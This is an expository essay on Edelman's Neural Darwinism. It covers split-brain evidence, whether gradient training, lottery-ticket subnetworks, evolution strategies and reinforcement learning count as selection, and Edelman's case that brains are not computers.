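The theory can explain this because each hemisphere keeps its own connections between cortical areas and its own loops with the thalamus, and so could sustain a dynamic core. Rivalry supports the idea that one hemisphere is enough. Robert O'Shea and Paul Corballis tested people with a severed callosum and found that rivalry occurred within each hemisphere, much as it does in other people. This finding is evidence against Miller's proposal that rivalry is a contest between the hemispheres. Miller had argued for it because stimulating one hemisphere changed how long each picture stayed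 visible.

It is less clear whether such people have one conscious scene or two. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could not compare pictures on opposite sides of their visual field, but could report with either hand whether and where something had appeared anywhere in it. Pinto concluded that their perception was divided but their consciousness was not. Edelman's theory suggests that losing the main link would leave two cores, unless lower connections hold them together. The patients could also have responded this way without a single shared experience, if signals passed through the brainstem or one hemisphere observed what the body was doing.

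In people born without a corpus callosum, the two hemispheres can still coordinate through other routes. Michael Tyszka and colleagues scanned eight such people in 2011 and found that activity in matching areas of the two hemispheres still rose and fell together, much as usual. These fluctuations take many seconds, so we can infer little from them about the rapid synchrony that disappeared when Andreas Engel and Wolf Singer's team cut the callosum in cats.

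In an intact brain, synchrony between the hemispheres may still influence what a person sees. Bownds (2015), in *watching brain oscillations drive*, describes an experiment with flashing shapes that people can see as moving either sideways or up and down. Seeing sideways motion requires the hemispheres to combine their signals. Researchers applied weak alternating currents to the scalp at about 40 cycles per second. People saw sideways motion for longer when the currents increased coherence between the hemispheres, and saw more vertical motion when the currents reduced it. This goes beyond correlation, although the currents may also have changed activity within each hemisphere. The result fits the evidence from people without a callosum, because a connection can shape what someone experiences without being necessary for experience.

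### Why rivalry does not test selection

The strongest evidence here supports only the claim that some kinds of perception depend on signals returning to earlier areas. Edelman's larger claim is that experience requires continuing reentry between perception and value-category memory. That claim remains untested, because none of these experiments interrupted this loop without disrupting the rest of perception.

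The results provide no evidence about selection, even though rivalry may look selective because two patterns compete and one wins. A simulation can reproduce the alternation with two fixed populations of neurons that inhibit each other and gradually fatigue. The stronger population suppresses the other until fatigue weakens it, and then the two switch roles. This model doesn't require the populations to develop from a varied repertoire or synapses to grow stronger because of past success.

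Selection in Edelman's sense happened earlier, while the brain was developing the circuits that now compete. The MEG experiments recorded adults over a short period and did not examine how those circuits arose. Even if researchers proved that reentry is necessary for experience, the circuits that carry it could have formed through selection, directed growth or both.

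## Gradient-trained networks: is there selection among repertoires?

Testing for selection in a brain is hard because nobody can record all of an animal's connections before and after it learns. In an artificial neural network, researchers can save the weight, or strength, of every connection before training and then rerun the experiment with a single change. Most current AI systems learn by gradient training, which adjusts each weight in the direction that most reduces a computed error. Whether this process involves selection is a separate question from whether the networks have experiences.

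### A gradient step

Take a network with two inputs and one output, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, the inputs are 1 and 2, and the correct output, t, is 1. The network's output is −0.5, which is 1.5 too low. If the error measure is half the squared difference between y and t, a gradient step changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = −η × (y − t) × xᵢ,

where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.15 to 0.65 and the second by 0.3 to −0.2, so the output improves to 0.25. After two more steps the output is about 0.81, and the second weight has crossed zero to 0.025.

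In a network with many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation works backward from the error to calculate which way each weight should move and how far. This is what Edelman meant by instruction. The network doesn't try several settings and keep the best one. Darwin III's value signal was much less specific, because every connection it reached received the same number.

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, describe gradient training as selection. In their view, the random starting weights of a very large network provide abundant variation, and training amplifies the patterns that reduce error and diminishes the rest. They add that this happens only once, because training cannot produce new variation on top of what the network has already learned.

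This description fails for single weights, as the small example shows. Selection could have strengthened or weakened the negative weight relative to others, but the gradient made it positive. The description might still hold for larger units, if circuits that happen to be useful at the start of training come to dominate the trained network.

In some models, it is easy to check what the repertoire contained before learning. Stepanik could list the patterns that each of his random groups recognized before any learning, and half of the letters were each stable patterns in at most three groups. A gradient-trained network has no such list of circuits, so researchers have had to find them indirectly.

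### Winning tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large random network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could learn the task equally well by itself. They called it a winning ticket and looked for it as follows:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove some of the connections whose trained weights are closest to zero.
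4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values and train the smaller network.

They usually repeated the cycle many times, removing about a fifth of the remaining weights in each round. One of their networks had 266,000 weights and learned to recognize handwritten digits. With 21 percent of the weights left, it reached its best performance on held-out data 38 percent sooner than the full network. With 3.6 percent left, it still performed about as well as the full network.

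The most informative control kept the same connections but gave them new random weights. At 21 percent of the original size, the subnetwork with its original starting weights learned about 2.5 times as fast as the one with new weights and was half a percentage point more accurate. The difference therefore came from the starting weights, which is good evidence that variation present before training can affect later performance, as selection requires.

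Other details fit selection less well. Frankle and Carbin found that a winning ticket's weights moved further during training than other weights did, so the starting values made a circuit easier to train but didn't supply a finished one. The researchers also did the selecting themselves by removing connections, which ordinary training doesn't do. They conjectured that gradient training "seeks out" a well-initialized subnetwork inside the full network, but said they had not tested this.

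The result also failed to carry over directly to larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tried the procedure on ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. After they reset it to its starting weights, the pruned network scored 73.7 percent, 2.4 points below the full network. A subnetwork of the same size with randomly chosen connections did almost as well, scoring 73.1 percent.

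The procedure worked on large networks when the team reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. To find out why, they copied a network partway through training and trained the two copies on the same data in different random orders. They tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between the two results. If the error didn't rise along this line, the order of the data no longer affected which broad solution the network reached. The digit network passed this test from the start. A small photograph classifier, ResNet-20, passed it after 3 percent of its training, and ResNet-50 after about 20 percent. Subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only if they passed the same test.

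In ResNet-50, gradient training appears to create the winning subnetwork before anything could select it. This resembles the "group formation" that Crick saw in Edelman's simulation of the touch map.

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) adds detail without settling the question. It reports a search for favorable starting patterns in small networks whose internal features researchers can read. At the start, tickets and random subnetworks had almost the same density of near matches, meaning sites one defect away from a usable pattern (0.371 and 0.370). But the near matches were better placed in tickets, where 69.3 percent of the sites that held a finished pattern after training had started as near matches, compared with 54.6 percent in random subnetworks. The figure rose to 78.9 percent when the tickets started from weights taken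 ten epochs into training. Part of a ticket's structure therefore precedes training, and part appears soon after training begins. However, tickets should have some advantage because the researchers chose their connections using an already trained network.

In other networks the starting weights matter less. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) applies similar controls to networks in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number. In two image networks, ResNet18 and VGG11, subnetworks with redrawn weights were about as accurate as winning tickets, as long as each layer kept the same share of its connections. If redrawing the weights makes no difference, training can't have selected the original ones for their particular values. The tickets had a larger advantage in a small vision transformer. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) fairly describes the lottery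 ticket claim as "still a hypothesis", with substantial but not universal support.

### Choosing connections without training them

A winning ticket still has to be trained, but a stronger claim is that a random network already contains subnetworks that perform well with no change to any weight. In 2019, Hattie Zhou and colleagues found untrained subnetworks that correctly classified 65.4 percent of images on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, where random guessing would get 10 percent.

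Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, improved on this with a method that never changes the weights but gives each connection a score. The network uses only the connections with the highest scores in each layer, for example the top 30 percent. After each batch of images, the score of the connection from unit u to unit v changes by

Δs = −α × g × z × w,

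where α is the step size, g is the rate at which the error grows with the input to unit v, z is the output of unit u, and w is the fixed weight. In ordinary training, the weight itself would change by −α × g × z. The update for the score is the same quantity multiplied by the weight.

This small change in the formula separates selection from instruction. In the two-input example, ordinary training raised the weight of −0.5 until it became positive. Under the scoring rule, the score of the helpful weight of 0.5 rises, while the harmful weight stays at −0.5 and its score falls, so the network can drop a harmful connection but can't correct its weight.

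On ImageNet, the team found an untrained subnetwork with 20.6 million weights that scored 73.3 percent, the same as a trained network with 21.8 million. It came from a larger random network with 69 million weights, which reached 78.1 percent when trained normally. In the subnetwork's best case, all weights in a layer had the same size and only their signs were random. When the sizes varied too, the subnetwork's score fell to about 68 percent.

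A larger repertoire also helped in tests on CIFAR-10. When Ramanujan and colleagues widened the random network but kept the same number of connections in the final subnetwork, accuracy improved. The extra connections helped only by giving the method more to choose from. The researchers explained this with the same calculation that applies to antibodies. Each possible subnetwork has only a tiny chance of being good enough, but the number of subnetworks grows extremely fast with width.

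Shen, Yao and colleagues extended the idea to translation in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021). They generated one layer of random weights and built several layers from it by choosing different connections each time. With word representations taken from a trained model, these networks reached 98 and 92 percent of the scores of trained transformers on two translation tests.

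These networks meet the first three conditions for selection at the level of single connections. The connections exist beforehand, the error doesn't alter them, and some prevail over others. But the error affects each connection's score separately, so it assembles the successful circuit one connection at a time. Whole circuits don't compete for the task. This is a strong case of what Crick called synaptic selection, but not of selection among neuronal groups.

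In the *EVO 2019* abstracts edited by Mora and Esparcia-Alcázar (2019), Darrell Whitley described a method that selects among neurons instead of connections. It generates neurons at random and learns by finding combinations that work well together. Whitley related this to Neural Darwinism but thought Edelman's reliance on group selection was a weakness, because group selection is rare and unstable in nature. The comparison with nature is doubtful, since neurons don't breed, and group selection among animals is unstable largely because selfish members can outbreed cooperative ones within a group.

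### What the theorems prove

Mathematicians have shown that a large enough random network must contain subnetworks that perform well without training. According to *LotteryCodec* (2025), Eran Malach and colleagues proved in 2020 that a random network can contain a close approximation of any smaller target network. Their proof required the random network to be much larger than the target, by an amount that grows as a power of the target's size. Later proofs greatly reduced the required size, and *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) shows that the random network need only be a logarithmic factor wider than the target.

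The proof matches each weight in the target network with a sum of random weights. Suppose the target weight is 0.63 and the random network has the weights 0.41, −0.73, 0.22 and 0.90. None is close to 0.63, but 0.41 and 0.22 add up to it, so keeping those two connections and removing the others reproduces the weight. Ten random numbers have 1,024 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so a few extra connections allow a much closer match.

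Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, proved a similar result for attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word affects the processing of the others. Attention multiplies two matrices of weights, called the query and the key. Removing connections from one random matrix generally can't reproduce an arbitrary target, but the team showed that removing them from two random matrices can reproduce the product of the target's query and key matrices. Their experiments confirmed that the error shrinks exponentially as the random network gets wider. The proof covers transformers without normalization layers, but standard language models have them.

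These theorems guarantee that a suitable variant exists before learning starts, but this is weaker support for selection than it seems. If a random network contains an approximation of every smaller network, it contains terrible solutions as well as good ones. The starting weights then explain very little about what the network learns, because nearly all the information is in the choice of which connections to keep.

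LotteryCodec searches a random network for a subnetwork that represents a particular picture. The random weights contain no information about the picture, so that information must come from the search. Edelman's distinction between selection and instruction is clear when a signal picks one of a few ready-made circuits, but less so when it makes millions of separate choices among connections, because those choices specify the result almost as fully as setting the weights directly would.

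The theorems also don't show how to find the right subnetwork. Finding one is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large network. Ramanujan and colleagues used gradients to guide their search. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) reports a search that instead compares whole candidates. Sets of connections compete, and successful ones produce modified offspring. This search meets all four conditions for selection, but the tests used small networks and simple tasks, such as separating points on two rings.

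### New units and expert routing

Erden and Faltings mainly criticize gradient training for never renewing its variation. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues tested a remedy in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, in each of which it had to tell apart two new kinds of object from ImageNet. The network gradually lost its ability to learn. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear network.

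Their remedy, continual backpropagation, uses ordinary gradient steps but also regularly replaces a small fraction of the network's least useful units. It measures a unit's usefulness by its activity and the strength of its outgoing connections. A replacement starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb the rest of the network at first. The method protects new units from removal for a time, because they would otherwise score as useless before they could learn. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn new tasks.

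This method renews variation by replacing units that contribute little with new random ones, but it doesn't copy successful units. Gradient training then shapes the new units, so selection determines which units stay, while much of their usefulness comes from instruction.

It also doesn't solve the problem that concerns Erden and Faltings most, that networks forget old knowledge when they learn something new. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, points out that a network trained on two tasks together can learn both, so the forgetting doesn't come from a lack of capacity. When the tasks come one after the other, the error measures performance only on the current task, and nothing stops training from overwriting weights that the earlier task needs. Adding new units would not by itself protect those weights. A shortage of variation therefore explains the failure to learn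 new things better than it explains forgetting.

Expert routing looks more like Edelman's picture of the brain. Some language models have layers with many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router network that sends each piece of text to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 256 experts in most of its layers and uses eight of them for each piece of text, along with one that is always active. The experts start with different random weights and respond to different inputs, much as neuronal groups do in Edelman's account.

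Early versions had a runaway form of selection. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues reported that routers tended to send text to the same few experts. Those experts received more training, improved faster and were then sent even more text. Engineers regard this as a fault and correct it by spreading the work more evenly. Gradient training also shapes the experts throughout, so their final abilities depend much more on training than on their random starting weights. The router does select among existing circuits for each piece of text, but that selection does not itself change which circuits the network has.

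### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies do without backpropagation. The program makes a number of copies of a network, adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy, and measures how well each one performs. It then moves the original weights according to

Δθ = α × (1/N) × Σₙ Rₙεₙ,

where θ stands for all the weights, N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise in copy n, and Rₙ is that copy's reward relative to the average. The next round starts from the new weights with new noise.

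In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues used this method to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. They needed only about 30 copies per round, whereas earlier work had used thousands for far smaller networks. On an arithmetic puzzle, their method outperformed standard reinforcement learning. Later that year, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues used a form of noise that required less computation, which let them run much larger populations, and trained a language model from scratch without backpropagation.

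Here the variants exist before the reward, which is a single number for each copy and doesn't specify how any weight should change. Every round also brings new variation. But unlike natural selection, the method discards every copy and uses the failed ones as well as the successful ones to update the original. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the original and 1.1 and 0.9 in two copies, and the first copy does better than average while the second does worse by the same amount. The first result moves the weight toward 1.1 and the second moves it away from 0.9, so both raise it equally. The next round starts from a network that combines the changes and may not match any copy tested.

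With many copies and little noise, this blend points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the reward. Evolution strategies thus find by trial and error roughly the step that gradient training calculates directly. The two methods can produce similar networks, so an observer can't tell from a trained network's behavior whether it learned by selection, and has to know how it was trained.

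### Rewarded answers and the replicator equation

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning on the models' own answers. The model produces several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a simplified case, the mathematics is identical to that of a standard model of natural selection.

Suppose a model can give only a fixed set of answers to one question. It gives answer i with probability pᵢ and receives reward rᵢ. Each answer has an adjustable number θᵢ, and its probability is exp(θᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(θⱼ) over all the answers. The natural policy gradient is a version of gradient training that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not by how much the underlying numbers change. For this set of answers, it raises θᵢ by η × (rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the average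 reward. For small steps, the probabilities then change by

Δpᵢ = η × pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄).

Evolutionary biologists call this the replicator equation. In their version, pᵢ is a type's share of the population and rᵢ is its reproductive success. With a step size of 1, three answers change as follows.

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.14 | 0.56 |
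| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.16 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.02 | 0.08 |

The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.36. Each answer's own reward stays the same, so in Price's equation the whole gain comes from the covariance term. Selection can only amplify answers that already have some probability. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, however good it is, because the change in an answer's probability is proportional to its current probability.

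The match with evolution depends on the type of gradient. An ordinary gradient step with the same numbers gives probabilities of about 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The probability of answer C rises from 0.100 to 0.105, even though C is wrong, because the step pushes the more common wrong answer down harder. Ordinary policy gradients favor better answers on average, but they don't follow the replicator equation exactly.

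Real language models depart from it further. The same weights produce all of a model's answers, so a training step that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of many others, including answers the model has never produced. This gives training a crude form of copying with variation. Rewarding one good proof makes similar proofs more likely, and some of those will be new.

The same event can therefore be selection among answers and instruction within the network. A single reward favors some answers over others without specifying a better one. Backpropagation then turns that reward into a separate adjustment for each weight. The selected units are pieces of behavior, closer to the brief patterns of activity in Changeux's mental Darwinism than to Edelman's neuronal groups.

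### Does such training only amplify?

If reinforcement learning worked exactly like the replicator equation, it could never teach a model to give an answer it could not already give. Researchers argued in 2025 over how far this limit applies in practice.

A language model gives almost every possible text some probability above zero, so in principle it can nearly always produce a correct answer. The existence of a variant is therefore uninformative, as with the theorems about random networks. It is more useful to measure whether the model produces a correct answer within a given number of attempts.

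Yang Yue and colleagues used this measure in April 2025 to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when they had one or a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the original models caught up and often solved more problems. Yue's team concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

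Suppose a model solves one problem on 30 percent of its attempts and another on 2 percent. After training, it solves the first on 95 percent and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, its average success rate rises from 16 to 47.5 percent. But with 256 attempts at each, the original model would have a better than 99 percent chance of solving both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

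The replicator equation doesn't predict this loss, because it raises the probability of any correct answer that isn't already at zero. The loss has to come from what the equation leaves out. Training samples only a few answers to each question. If a model is right 2 percent of the time and gives 16 answers, all 16 will be wrong 72 percent of the time. A method that compares answers to the same question then gets no training signal from that question, while training on other questions keeps changing the shared weights.

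In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported a different result after much longer training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. They worked to keep its answers varied and periodically reset the reference model that limited how far it could drift. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original had failed on every attempt. The gains tended to be largest where the original model was weak.

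The two results are compatible if a long training run can build on its earlier gains. Suppose a hard problem requires two unusual steps, each of which the model takes 1 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the model will take both on 1 attempt in 10,000. Training on easier problems that require just one of the steps can raise the rate of each to 50 percent, and the model will then take both on a quarter of its attempts. Each stage of training amplifies something the model could already do, but together the stages make a very rare solution common.

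An experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues later in 2025 supports this explanation. They taught a model invented operations on text and then rewarded it for correctly combining two of them. The model became better at longer combinations that it had not practiced. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Because the researchers had invented the operations, the model could not have learned these combinations from its earlier training data.

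Other studies from that year had mixed results. Fang Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning sometimes gave models access to new solutions, but that models generally lost access to more solutions than they gained. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that such studies count any right answer as a success, even though a model with hundreds of attempts can reach one through faulty reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct too, the trained models kept their advantage even with many attempts. In December, Charlie Zhang and colleagues trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what each had learned before reinforcement learning. It extended what the models could do only when the problems were just beyond their existing ability.

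Zhang's result is the most useful of these because it shows that both sides can be right, depending on how hard the training problems are. The problems must be hard enough to leave something to learn but easy enough that the model has some successes to reward. But most of these experiments used small models, and their results may not hold for the much larger models that AI companies train for longer.

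### Which methods involve selection

The methods differ in what they select and in whether they replace the variation they use up.

| Method | What gains over its rivals | What decides | Is variation renewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient training | Possibly connections with suitable starting weights | A separate error signal for each weight | No |
| Winning tickets | Connections that end training with large weights | Researchers, when they prune | No |
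| Untrained subnetworks | Connections with fixed weights | A gradient for each score, or a genetic search | Only in the genetic search, which produces new combinations |
| Unit replacement | Units that contribute more to the network | A measure of usefulness | Yes, with fresh random units |
| Expert routing | Experts, for each piece of text | A trained router | No |
| Evolution strategies | Random changes to the whole network | A reward for each copy | Yes, in every round |
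| Reinforcement learning on answers | Answers the model has produced | A reward for each answer | Partly, because new answers tend to become less varied |

Ordinary gradient training is the weakest example of selection among repertoires. Starting weights affect which connections become important, at least in small networks, but the error changes those connections so much that most of the improvement doesn't come from choosing among them. Erden and Faltings are right that gradient training doesn't renew variation, but "selection" describes the rest of the process only loosely. Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning on answers are much better examples, because their rewards come after the variants have been produced and don't specify new ones.

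None of these methods closely matches Edelman's repertoires, in which many differently built circuits inside one brain compete to do the same job. Evolution strategies compare whole networks, and reinforcement learning compares answers from a single network. Unit replacement and expert routing select among parts of one network, but most of what the surviving parts can do comes from gradient training. A closer match would need several complete circuits for the same task within one network, and a way to strengthen the better circuits as wholes without an error signal that corrects each connection.

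## The conscious artifact: Edelman's case that brains are not computers

In a postscript to *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* (1992), Edelman argued that the brain is not a computer, and he repeated parts of the argument for the rest of his life. Yet he also hoped to build a conscious machine whose brain would run on a computer. Whether these views are consistent depends on what he meant by "computer".

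### Three meanings of "computer"

In the narrowest sense, a computer runs a stored program, a list of instructions that someone wrote in advance. The word can also mean a system that manipulates symbols with fixed meanings according to formal rules. In the broadest sense, a process is computable if some program could reproduce it, even if the process itself contains no program. The weather may be computable in this sense.

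In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle also distinguishes three questions: whether the brain is a digital computer, whether the mind is a program, and whether a computer can simulate the brain. He thinks the mind is clearly not a program, because a program consists only of formal rules, while thoughts have meanings. That doesn't settle the other two questions.

When Edelman argued that brains are not computers, he usually had in mind the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a finite table of rules. Given enough tape and time, it can calculate anything a digital computer can.

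### The argument, premise by premise

A Turing machine's tape carries unambiguous symbols from a finite set. Edelman argued that the world is not a coded tape, because the signals that reach an animal vary continuously and can mean many things. The same patch of brown could be a lion or dry grass. This counts against symbol processing if the senses must deliver ready-made symbols. But a program can learn to find a lion in a digital camera's image, even though the pixel values are just as ambiguous.

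Continuous variation is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because neurons are noisy. Suppose a cell's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and random fluctuations shift it by about 1 millivolt. Much smaller differences get lost in the noise, so seven binary digits, which distinguish 128 levels, record the voltage about as precisely as the cell can use it. Small errors can grow, so a simulation would soon diverge from the original brain's exact course, as would a second brain with the same wiring but its own noise.

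His next premise was that no two brains have the same wiring. In *Making up the Mind*, the neurologist Oliver Sacks (1993) reports Edelman's view that such variability would be catastrophic for almost any computational system. The variability does rule out a program that depends on one exact wiring diagram. But computers with different chips can run the same program, and artificial neural networks that start training from different random weights can learn the same task.

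Edelman also argued that the symbols on a brain's supposed tape have "no preassigned meanings" and that no teacher or programmer specifies the brain's inputs and outputs (quoted in Conscious Entities, 2014). This is his best premise, because it rules out a program that someone wrote, and anyone who thinks the brain processes symbols must then explain how those symbols acquired their meanings. But a process can still be computable if nobody assigned meanings to its parts.

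Finally, the postscript contrasts the Turing machine's finite number of internal states and deterministic rules with the brain's apparently unlimited states and indeterminate behavior. This is the weakest premise. Only the machine's table is finite, while its tape can hold an unlimited number of different patterns. Letting a Turing machine toss a fair coin doesn't enable it to compute any function that an ordinary one cannot.

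| Premise | Does it rule out a stored program? | Does it rule out symbol processing? | Does it rule out a computable process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world is not a coded tape | No | Only if the senses must supply the symbols | No |
| No two brains have the same wiring | Only a program that needs exact wiring | No | No |
| No programmer fixes meanings | Yes, if someone must have written it | Only if symbols need someone to assign their meanings | No |
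| Brain states seem unlimited and indeterminate | Only a deterministic program | Only with deterministic rules | No |

The premises therefore support the conclusion that the brain does not run a program anyone wrote. They also count against the symbolic artificial intelligence of the 1980s, which relied on rules and categories that programmers supplied. They do not settle whether a computer could reproduce everything the brain does.

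Edelman sometimes made a stronger claim. Fehlinger (2000) quotes his conjecture with Tononi that there are only two fundamental kinds of system, "Turing machines and selectional systems". If this means that a Turing machine cannot carry out selection, Darwin III is a counterexample, because its simulated creature and world both ran on a digital computer. The conjecture is more plausible as a claim that selection came before logic, since natural selection produced the animals that later invented logic.

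He also used a clinical story in an interview with Kruglinski (2009), *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?*. A patient who was unaware of his left side said his own left hand was the doctor's. When the doctor objected that he couldn't have three hands, the patient replied that a man with three arms must have three hands. Edelman took this as evidence that the brain recognizes patterns and fills in gaps instead of working by logic, but the patient reasoned validly from a mistaken perception.

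### What the 2011 paper proposed

Edelman, Gally and Baars proposed a conscious artifact mainly as a research tool. Nobody can trace every chain of causes through a living brain, but researchers can record every simulated neuron and connection in a machine.

Edelman and colleagues described a device that explores its surroundings and learns by itself. Its simulated brain would contain a dynamic core, a global workspace and a value system. The paper gives no detailed design for combining them.

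Their main benchmark was imagery, such as mental rotation. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether they depicted the same three-dimensional object. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees of rotation between the two views, as if they were turning the object in their minds.

Imagery suits the theory because reentry is supposed to let a visual area respond to an object that is no longer there much as if it were still present. Edelman and colleagues called success at this test only "suggestive of consciousness". They were right to be cautious, since a graphics program can rotate an object by recalculating its coordinates. Researchers would have to examine how the device produced the image as well as whether its answer was correct.

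Edelman also wanted the artifact to report its experiences, and said in *Conscious artifacts*, a video recorded in 2005, that it would need something equivalent to language. He told Kruglinski that scientists should keep changing their tests without telling the artifact what they were testing. That would be a demanding test for a machine that had developed its language from its own experience. It is much weaker for today's language models, which have learned from human writing how people describe experiences and can produce similar descriptions whether or not they have experiences.

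According to the paper, computing speed and memory might limit the project if the workspace needed several million neurons and billions of synapses, although far fewer might be enough for imagery alone. In 2009, Edelman said his group's most complex robots had fewer than a million neurons and perhaps 10 million synapses. He and Izhikevich had also simulated a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses, with anatomy modeled on a cat's brain. This model kept firing without input and produced rhythms like those of a real cortex. Edelman considered such spontaneous activity necessary for consciousness, but much simpler simulated networks have it too.

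Computer capacity is probably no longer the main obstacle. In 2013, researchers in Japan and Germany used the K supercomputer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. Computing one second of activity took 40 minutes, which is 2,400 times slower than a brain and far too slow to control a robot. But the network had thousands of times more synapses than the 2011 paper suggested might be necessary. Knowing which circuits to simulate and how to recognize success is harder.

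### Built, not programmed

Edelman answered the apparent contradiction by saying that his devices, which he called "noetic," were built to learn rather than programmed to behave. Clancey (1993), in *The Biology of Consciousness*, explains that noetic devices act on their environment through selection and sort what they encounter according to value, whereas a conventional robot follows a program.

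Edelman illustrated the difference with soccer. The designers of a conventional program have to anticipate what might happen on the field. His group instead put a simulated brain in control of a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle, and trained it through practice games. He reported that it beat a conventionally programmed Segway from Carnegie Mellon University in all five games. The result is encouraging for learning as an approach, but five games against one opponent can't show that the winning machine was something other than a computer.

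His devices still depended on programs at a lower level. Edelman told Kruglinski that his group used simple equations to imitate the firing of neurons. A well-known set that Izhikevich published in 2003 calculates a cell's voltage v and a recovery variable u:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

I is the incoming current, and a and b set the type of neuron. When v reaches 30 millivolts, the cell fires and the program resets both variables. If v is −65, u is −13 and I is 10, the voltage rises at 169 − 325 + 140 + 13 + 10 = 7 millivolts per millisecond, so a program that advances one millisecond at a time next sets v to −58.

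Every such step is an algorithm, and so is the whole simulation. The programmers don't include any instructions for recognizing a ball or deciding where to kick it. "Built, not programmed" therefore fairly describes how the behavior arises, but it doesn't mean that the brain controlling the behavior isn't a program.

Edelman did not always accept this. *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (5 of 6)* quotes the journalist John Horgan's account of a conversation in which Edelman told him that if a computer is something driven by algorithms, the robot Darwin IV is not one. Edelman said that other robots could only fake biological behavior, while his would recover from a scrambled line of code "like a wounded organism". Horgan observed that neural networks and many conventional programs can also recover from errors. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Edelman's use of a robot to support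 his theory showed that Edelman, too, believed the brain was a computer.

Edelman gave a better answer in the 2009 interview, where he accepted that a computer can simulate a brain but said that the simulated brain still has to deal with ambiguous signals from the real world. Its behavior therefore depends on events its programmers could not have listed in advance. The same is true of any program that learns from a camera, so this doesn't distinguish his devices from other computers.

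Horgan also asked whether all neural networks learn without specific instructions. Edelman replied that their designers have to define the inputs and outputs. This distinction was reasonable for networks that learned from labeled examples, but many current networks learn by predicting missing parts of their data. Their designers still choose the error that training reduces, just as Edelman's group chose Darwin IV's values, which made red good and blue bad. Gradient training and selection change connections differently, but neither requires programmers to write down what the system learns.

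### When is a simulation the real thing?

Searle pointed out in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But a simulated calculator does add. The dispute is therefore over whether consciousness depends on particular physical effects, as rain does, or only on organization, as addition does.

Functionalists take the second view. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, so any system with the right organization can have it, whatever the system is made of. David Chalmers defended a similar conclusion with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in the same way. The person's behavior never changes, and it would be odd if their experience faded without their noticing.

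Edelman criticized functionalism but accepted much of this. Fehlinger quotes his 1989 view that the brain's intricate anatomy and chemistry would probably place "severe (but not unique) constraints" on a conscious artifact. In 1992 he wrote that, in principle, one could "simulate a brain that has primary consciousness" if the simulation had the right parts. He therefore denied that almost any material and design would do, but he allowed that a digital simulation could be conscious, a possibility the 2011 proposal depends on.

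### Does consciousness require life?

Seth recalls Edelman saying that brains do not work with "logic and a clock". In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth goes further and argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. What a brain does is hard to separate from what it is made of, whereas a program can move from one computer to another. Turing's form of computation also specifies the order of steps but not how long they take, while neurons act in continuous time. Above all, Seth thinks experience is rooted in how the brain predicts and regulates the body to keep it alive.

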